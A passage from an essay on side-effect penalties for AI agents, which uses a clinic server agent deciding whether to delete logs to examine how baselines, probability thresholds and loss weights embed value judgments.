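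The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose that if nobody frees any space, the full disk is as likely to bring down the booking system as the missing logs are. Compared with doing nothing, the deletion no longer raises the probability of a booking failure or a leak, so its total falls from 14.8 to 2.8. Compared with what a careful engineer would do, which is to copy the logs first, its total is still 14.8. Under the first baseline, the agent only has to leave the clinic no worse off than if it had done nothing, while under the second it has to meet a standard of care.

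Lindner and colleagues say that a baseline should represent safe behavior, which already requires a view of what counts as safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a driving agent's baseline is letting go of the wheel, the baseline includes a crash, so the agent can spill coffee in the car without a penalty. They suggest "follow the road" as the baseline, but note that such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general.

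A probability threshold then determines whose losses count. A threshold of 0.01 excludes the patient's loss of privacy, and a threshold of 0.05 also excludes the clinic's loss of its booking system. Facts about the servers can't establish that 0.01 is the right threshold. A designer could defend it by pointing to the computation needed to include rare effects, but would still have to decide that saving this computation justified ignoring the patient's loss.

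The loss figures contain the most obvious value judgment. In the table, a leaked record counts as five times as bad as a booking failure, 1,000 against 200. If the leak counted as 100, the total would be 11.2, and if it counted as 10,000, the total would be 50.8. The designer could instead take the figures from insurance payments or court awards, but then insurers and juries would have made the judgment.

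### Some values or all of them

The best argument for keeping values out of a side-effect penalty is that the penalty would still work if designers failed to teach an agent what people care about. Designers want these penalties mainly because that teaching may fail, and a penalty that relies on it can fail at the same time. Experiments with attainable utility seem to show that a value-free penalty is possible, since agents with a few random goals avoided wedging a crate in a corner without being told that it mattered.

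Those gridworlds contained little except the agent, its goal and the objects that the researchers wanted it to treat carefully, so almost any random goal involved something relevant. A random goal in a real building would more often involve dust, air currents or the arrangement of paper clips. The researchers had in effect made the most important value judgment when they decided what to put in the grid.

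The safety argument still gives designers good reason to avoid values that the agent must work out for itself, but it does not require them to avoid values altogether. If people make a value judgment in advance and write it into the penalty in simple terms, the agent can fail to learn human values without affecting that judgment. A list of toxic chemicals reflects human concerns, but it works whether or not the agent shares them, provided that the agent can identify the chemicals.

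The opposing argument is that a designer who includes some values will end up needing all of them, because an agent's actions can affect almost anything and every omitted concern is a possible loophole. Lindner and colleagues similarly say that the values in a penalty must be good enough across every possible state, which makes them as easy to get wrong as the original reward.

Naiff and Goel accept that measuring impact requires values, but give three reasons why it should require fewer of them than a full account of what people want. The first is that a low-impact agent should stay close to the baseline, so the measure mostly needs to be accurate for small changes. For large changes, it only has to be high enough to deter the agent, and an overestimate makes the agent somewhat less useful but does no damage. This argument is convincing when inaction is safe, but less so for an agent that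 monitors patients, where an exaggerated penalty could prevent an urgent treatment.

Their second reason is that designers can use stand-ins for value judgments. The moon's disappearance would count as a large impact even to someone who doesn't care about the moon, because so much else would change. Stand-ins work well for catastrophes but badly for harms like the leaked record, which changes little that a program could easily measure.

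The third reason is that people agree more about what is important than about what is good. Naiff and Goel note that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. When people disagree about the size of an impact, the designer can use the highest rating anyone gives. But this works only for small groups. If each person has an independent 1% chance of finding an action unacceptable, ten people will all accept it about 90% of the time. With 1,000 people, the chance that nobody objects is about 1 in 23,000, so the agent would do almost nothing. The designer then has to decide whose ratings count, which is a value judgment.

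These reasons are strongest for an agent with limited reach. The server agent can affect files, bookings and records, and its designer can ignore most of what people disagree about. The designer does not even need an exact figure for the leak. If the free space is worth 12 and the other losses come to 10.8, the agent should delete the logs only if

10.8 + 0.004 × L < 12

where L is the loss from a leaked record. This is true when L is below 300, so the designer only has to judge whether a leak is worse than one and a half booking failures. An agent that could influence elections or the climate would require many more comparisons, and people would disagree about more of them.

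The operator alone should not make even the single comparison for the server, because the operator gains the disk space while the patient bears the loss if the record leaks.
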